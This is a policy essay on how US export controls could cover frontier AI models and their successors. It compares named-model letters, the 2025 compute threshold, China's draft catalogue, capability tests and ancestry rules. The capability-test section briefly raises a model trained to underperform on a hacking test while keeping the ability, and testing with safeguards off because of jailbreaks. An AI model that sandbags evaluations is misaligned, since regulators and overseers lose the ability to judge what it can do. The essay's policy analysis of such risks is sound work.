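A developer's foreign staff can train and use a successor model like anyone else at the company until Commerce names it. If Commerce does, they lose access at once. By then, some of them will know the model better than any of their colleagues, including how its safeguards fail.

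If Commerce had named Model 2 on 15 July in a letter like the first one in June, Anthropic would have had to remove the model from every tool its foreign staff used, probably within hours, and then apply for licences that take two months on average. Such a letter can stop future use of a model, but it can't control what foreign staff already learned while building it, including how Anthropic trained it.

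A rule on weights like the one from 2025 would instead cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them, so it could apply to Model 2 even if no one in government knew its name. Foreign employees with permanent jobs could keep using the model before and after its release. Anthropic would have to watch where it stored the weights from the start, but nothing would change for most of its staff on the day Commerce found out about the model.

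A weights rule would also fill a gap that has little to do with nationality. In July no export control named Model 2, so an American employee could have taken its weights to Toronto without breaking a control specific to the model. Doing so would have broken Anthropic's rules and probably trade-secret law, but those protect the company's property and don't stop the company from sending the weights there itself. The rule would have required both the employee and Anthropic to meet the security conditions or get a licence.

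A rule on weights would also be better for outside testers. Under an order like June's, Anthropic would need a licence to let the UK's AI Security Institute query a successor. A rule on weights would let the institute test the model over a network, and would apply only if the institute needed its own copy.

A rule restricting the weights doesn't cover the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that make training more efficient. These are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. According to the report, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained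 a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing this knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the middle level of their scheme, companies classify their data and run programmes to detect insider threats. The top two levels can involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such measures would probably change how a company works. The measures would apply to American and foreign staff alike.

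Commerce could instead use the deemed-export rule to require a licence before a company teaches its training methods to a foreign person. This would cover a successor from its first day of development, unlike a letter that names a finished model. It would also keep foreign researchers from helping to build the model, which would do much more harm than barring them from using Mythos 5 for two weeks.

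## How could a control be written to cover successors and equivalents?

A control can cover a model's successors if it describes what made the model worrying instead of only naming it. BIS did this for chips in 2022, when its letter to Nvidia named two products and also covered any future Nvidia chip of similar performance. Commerce therefore had a template almost four years before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

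The hard part is choosing which property of a model the control should describe. A chip's speed is on its data sheet, but nobody knows how well a new model can hack until someone tests it. Drafters have therefore often used substitutes that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. These substitutes miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. A better description still wouldn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export, because it only determines which models the control covers.

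### Nvidia's chips and their equivalents

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement also covered "any future NVIDIA integrated circuit" whose peak speed and chip-to-chip data speed both reached levels "roughly equivalent to the A100". Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the securities filing in which Nvidia described the requirement.

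The filing calls the H100 "forthcoming", so the government had named one successor before Nvidia was selling it. The control covered any other successors by performance, and it also covered servers containing the chips and technology to support or develop them. A letter to Anthropic with similar wording could have restricted the training of the next model as well as its use.

The clause covered only Nvidia's chips, so the government had to notify AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, separately. AMD reported new restrictions the same week, according to Fortune (2022). BIS covered the rest of the industry with its rule of 7 October, 42 days after the letter to Nvidia.

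Because the clause said "both", it didn't cover a chip that fell short on either measure, and the October rule had the same weakness. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS closed this gap about a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the data-exchange test.

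Nvidia responded with the H20. *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes the chip as explicitly designed to comply with the earlier curbs. BIS's revised measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores 296 × 8, or 2,368, just under one of the rule's limits of 2,400. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a chip is running a finished model.

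In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covers "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The drafters had replaced "both" with "or", so a new chip that was slow in only one of these ways would still need a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that the control also extended to AMD's MI308 chip and to equivalents. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments as a result (NVIDIA, 2025).

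A company that sells a weaker product because of an export control is partly doing what the government wanted, though critics often treat the A800 and the H20 as evasion. The H20 was a problem because BIS had measured computing speed while customers increasingly cared about memory. A control on models could have the same problem if it measured the wrong ability.

Lutnick could have written the control to cover "Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and any future Anthropic model with roughly equivalent cyber capabilities". That wording would have included Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic would also have had to test Model 2's hacking ability before letting foreign staff use it.

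He would have needed to specify how to measure equivalence. For example, a clause based on Anthropic's general capability index would have covered Claude Opus 5 despite its weaker cyber scores. A letter to Anthropic could not have restricted OpenAI, however it was worded.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

The January 2025 rule on model weights used a training-compute threshold instead of naming models. The heading of its control-list entry, 4E091, reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'" (govinfo). Parameters are the weights, and an operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

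BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The proxy's main advantage is that developers decide how much computing power to use before they start training, so a company can know months in advance that the finished weights will need a licence, whatever it calls the model.

For a simple model, the rule gives a formula:

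operations = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, usually counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the token and about four more to adjust the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2.5 × 10¹³, or 1.5 × 10²⁶, operations, which is over the threshold.

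Operations spent on fine-tuning are added to this total, so a fine-tuned copy of a covered model stays covered. For models made abroad, the BIS text expressly includes fine-tuned or quantised versions. BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made models trained on certain advanced chips subject to American rules. Unlike Lutnick's letter, the threshold could therefore apply to a foreign rival.

The rule also had a clause on distillation, which covered small models that had copied large ones. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training it. The rule treated checkpoints of the same model as one model, so a developer couldn't stay under the 10% threshold by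 splitting the data generation among them.

BIS excluded published weights from the control. Someone who trained an open-weight model further was also outside the rule unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Closed models below that reference amount were also excluded, even if they were over 10²⁶. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the excluded models more simply as closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

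This exclusion would have narrowed the control as open-weight models improved. If the rule had been in force when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, Anthropic could have asked BIS whether Mythos 5 still needed a licence. The June letter had no such exclusion and would have stayed in force until Lutnick withdrew it. But the exclusion compared models on "widely used benchmarks", most of which measure general ability, so it could have exempted a closed model that was still unusually good at hacking.

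Under a fixed threshold, more models also need a licence as training budgets grow, including ones with no unusual capability of concern. When BIS published the rule, it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and described the threshold as marking the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released the following month, exceeded the threshold.

The Trump administration has now removed the rule from the EAR through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The deletion of entry 4E091 took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. This can slow the training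 of rival models but doesn't restrict the weights of American models.

### A successor that uses less computing power

Suppose a developer trains a model called Larch with the 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations calculated above. A year later it trains a successor, Aspen, from scratch. Training Aspen's 500 billion weights on 26.7 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just over half of Larch's total.

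Aspen can still be the better model because training methods have improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a year of progress makes each operation worth 2^(12 ÷ 8), or about 2.8, of the old ones. Aspen's training is then worth:

8 × 10²⁵ × 2.83 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ of Larch's operations

This is about 50% more than Larch had. Suppose Larch completes a simulated attack in 20% of attempts and Aspen in 40%. The 2025 rule would require a licence for Larch but not for Aspen, even though Aspen is more dangerous.

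The distillation clause could change the result. If 4 trillion of Aspen's training tokens came from Larch, they would account for 15% of its training. Generating them takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10²⁴ in total. The developer would then have to count:

8 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁶ + 8 × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

Aspen would be well over the threshold. But if the developer used only 2.5 trillion tokens from Larch, they would make up about 9% of the training data and Aspen's total would fall back to 8 × 10²⁵. A company that planned its training data with the rule in mind could easily stay under 10%.

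BIS could lower the threshold each year to keep up with better methods. To cover models as good as a 10²⁶ model from the year before, it would have to cut the threshold to about 3.5 × 10²⁵. The lower threshold would cover many more models, including some inefficient ones that are worse than Larch. The threshold also doesn't count computing power used after training, though a model often does better when it works on a problem for longer.

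### China's three alternative tests

China has proposed using more than one test to reduce these gaps. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. The draft covers the weights and key checkpoints of any model that meets one of three tests.

One test is a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in the American rule. Another is size, and Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The remaining test appears to be a performance ranking, judging from the headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

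The size test covers some models that a compute threshold doesn't. Suppose a training run will take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and an engineer copies the checkpoint saved 80% of the way through. That checkpoint has used only 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the American rule wouldn't have covered it. But it already has as many weights as the finished model, so the Chinese draft would cover it if that number is more than 2 trillion and the checkpoint counts as a key one.

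But size is a poor guide to ability. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. A model with 2.1 trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token needs only about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. It would need a licence in China even if it were mediocre. Aspen wouldn't meet the size test or the compute test, so only its ranking could bring it under the draft.

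A control based on a ranking would cover a successor that outperforms the old model without anyone having to amend the control. But a developer can't know in advance where its model will rank, and its legal position could change because a competitor released a better model. The developer might also avoid a high rank by keeping its model out of public comparisons.

The draft also defines some technologies by what they do. It would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue* (2026). These entries are closer to what worried American officials about Mythos 5 than any threshold based on the number of operations.

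Like the American rule, the draft leaves out hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces. It also excludes technology already public. Future open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would be granted more or less on filing. A Chinese developer could therefore still publish a model equal to Mythos 5 for anyone to download, as Moonshot did in November.

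China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, including exports already under way. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministry can also require registration in other situations by notifying the exporter, a power somewhat like BIS's "is informed" letters. Registration lets officials see what companies are exporting while they decide what to restrict. The American government had no such system in June.

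### A test of what the model can do

A control could cover any model that passes a test of hacking ability, without referring to substitutes. The executive order of 2 June 2026 took a step towards this by directing the Treasury, Defense and Commerce secretaries to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*. The secretaries were to use this process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

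The order allowed 60 days for the process, until 1 August. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic after ten days, and Forecast International points out that the process was almost certainly unfinished by then. So he had no agreed threshold to cite, even if he had wanted one.

No threshold has become public since, but the process is classified, so officials may have set one. The White House's September request about British testing reportedly applied to every new frontier model, which suggests that officials had some idea of which models counted, though they could equally have been deciding case by case. The order set up a voluntary scheme, so a threshold would create a licence requirement only if Commerce referred to it in a letter or a rule.

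Amodei had proposed a stronger measure in a blog post published in June, before the export order. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity, and he wanted protection against political favouritism. The June order had a similar purpose, but it included no published test and no such protection.

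A capability test deals best with Aspen, because it does not depend on how the developer made the model. It also covers a rival's equally capable model and a distilled copy, if their developers are subject to the control. A fine-tuned version that has really lost its hacking ability would rightly fall outside the control.

The wording of the test still matters. Fable 5 would do much worse than Mythos 5 on a hacking test because its classifiers block the questions. An official worried about jailbreaks would have to test the model with its safeguards off. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability, so testers would need enough access to check for that.

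Testers also need many more attempts than they usually make. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 20% and 40%, like those of Larch and Aspen, they would need about 80 attempts with each model. AISI made only ten when it compared Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and I wouldn't want criminal liability to depend on whether a model succeeded two times or three.

If a control depends on a test and developers know the exact questions, they can train a model to fail them, which is a good reason to keep the questions classified. But if the pass mark is also classified, a company can't know whether it needs a licence until officials tell it. The government could publish the pass mark and the kind of task, such as a specified success rate on simulated network attacks, and keep the particular networks secret.

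### Rules about where a model came from

Some laws that regulate AI developers generally, rather than exports, take into account how a model was derived from an earlier one. Their definitions could help an export control cover modified copies.

Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if its training compute for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". A bank that modified Larch would have to use more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations to meet this test, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

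The guidelines apply a different rule to the original developer. Its model begins with the large initial training run and remains the same model after any changes the developer makes. Under that rule, checkpoints from one run and versions fine-tuned by the developer would all count as one model, even if they had different names.

The developer's rule suits an export control better than a one-third test does. Under a one-third test, a company could escape a control on a named model by training it so much further that it counted as new, which would probably also make it more capable. The developer's rule would not allow this, but it could have made the June order broader than anyone seems to have wanted. If Anthropic made Mythos 5 by training Mythos Preview further, the Glasswing members who kept using the preview would have lost access to it too under that rule.

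California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines ancestry with a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model. Larch's operations would therefore count toward the total for a renamed or fine-tuned copy. Aspen would not be covered, because its developer trained it from scratch with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The law doesn't mention distillation, but it directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

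The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the computing cost was over $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring much of it closer to California's law, so the June wording shows one way to draft such a clause but may not match what New York now requires.

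New York's clause would cover a small model trained on Larch's answers even if they made up only 5% of its data, as long as the training counted as distillation. The federal clause had a 10% minimum. But New York's clause applied only when the new model was smaller than the one whose answers it was trained on. A foreign laboratory that used Claude's answers to train an equally large model might have fallen outside the definition, though that model could be more dangerous than a smaller one.

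Whoever enforces an ancestry rule also needs evidence that one model descends from another. For a distilled model, the developer's training records might be the only good evidence, and a foreign developer has little reason to share them.

### How the methods compare

The table shows how each method would treat the kinds of copy and successor whose status the June letter left unclear, and an equally capable model from a rival. The column on names assumes a letter to one company, like the one sent to Nvidia.

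| Case | Name plus equivalents | 2025 compute threshold | China's draft | Capability test | Ancestry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new name or safeguards | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if tested without safeguards | Covered |
| Fine-tuned or compressed copy | Covered if still as capable | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if still capable | Covered, unless heavy changes by another company make it new |
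| Earlier checkpoint | Covered if as capable | Covered once past 10²⁶ | Covered if a "key" checkpoint | Covered if capable | Covered if from the same run |
| Later checkpoint | Covered if as capable | Covered | Covered | Covered if still capable | Covered |
| Distilled model | Covered only if the same company made it | Covered if over 10²⁶, counting the teacher where required | Covered if it meets a test itself | Covered if capable | Covered only with a distillation clause |
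| Successor trained from scratch | Covered if as capable | Covered only if over 10²⁶ | Covered if it meets any test | Covered if capable | Not covered |
| Rival's equal model | Needs another letter | Covered if closed and over 10²⁶ | Covered if exported from China | Covered if subject to the control | Not covered |

The entries for the 2025 rule assume that the weights are unpublished and that no open-weight model has caught up.

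A letter is by far the fastest method, since it can take effect within hours. A threshold takes longer to write, but once in place it applies to a successor on the day training ends. At that point, a letter without an equivalence clause is no longer faster, because it doesn't cover the successor.

A compute threshold gives developers the best notice, because they can calculate a model's compute, and so can their investors and customers. An equivalence clause gives notice to the company that receives the letter, but "roughly equivalent" leaves it unsure about close cases. If the control uses a secret capability threshold, nobody outside the government can predict whether a model is covered.

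The compute threshold is also the easiest to avoid lawfully, because developers are already trying to use less computing power to save money. A company that trains Aspen may avoid the threshold without meaning to. Avoiding a capability test is harder, since the company has to make the model worse at hacking or conceal what it can do. Making the model worse at hacking would serve the government's purpose, as long as nobody can easily train the ability back in.

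A compute threshold overreaches most because it covers every very large closed model, including one that is useless for hacking. A test of cyber capability is much narrower, but it could still restrict a model that helps defenders more than attackers, since finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

Commerce could also combine these methods by using a compute threshold to decide which models developers must report and test, and requiring a licence only for those that exceed a published capability mark. It would have to set the reporting threshold low enough to include Aspen, perhaps at a fifth of Larch's compute. Developers would then have to test many harmless models, but a test is a much smaller burden than a worldwide licence requirement.

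I think a letter was a defensible tool for an emergency like the one officials believed they faced in June, but it should have named the models, included later versions of the same weights, and covered new Anthropic models that reached a stated result on a cyber test. An expiry date would also have forced Commerce to check whether rivals had caught up. Covering those rivals fairly would have required a general rule.

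### The temporary 0Y521 classification

One proposal is to issue that general rule through the 0Y521 series, a classification that the EAR already have for new technologies. BIS created the series in 2012 for items that the control list does not cover but that either give "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or need control for foreign policy reasons. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that shows the kind of item, so software is classified as 0D521 and technology as 0E521.

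BIS needs the State and Defense departments to agree before it uses the series, and it publishes the description of the item. Exporting the item to any country except Canada then requires a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case. The classification lasts for one year, but BIS can extend it, normally while the government asks other countries to adopt the same control.

In January 2020 BIS used the series to control software that trained neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The control named no product or company. It covered only software that met every one of several conditions, including having a graphical interface for marking examples of the object. This kept the control narrow, but a company could avoid it by selling similar software without the interface. The word "both" created the same weakness in Nvidia's first letter.

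To control Mythos 5, BIS could have published a 0E521 entry covering the unpublished weights of any model that completes a specified type of simulated attack at a stated rate. The entry would have applied to OpenAI and to Anthropic's successor models, and every developer could have read it. Two other departments would have had to agree to the description, whereas no other agency reviewed Lutnick's letter.

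A 0Y521 entry would have been slower than a letter, though BIS can put such a rule into effect on the day it is published. The agency could have sent the letter first and replaced it with the entry a few weeks later, much as it followed Nvidia's letter with the October rule. The entry's exemption for Canada would also have let Anthropic's Canadian engineers keep working, though their British colleagues would have had to wait for licences.

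The series applies only to items subject to the EAR. Published weights aren't, and neither are most models that foreign companies develop abroad, unless BIS also writes a rule like the 2025 one for models trained on American-controlled chips. A 0Y521 entry could have covered Mythos 5, its successors and GPT-5.5 if they met the test, but it couldn't have stopped anyone from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro.
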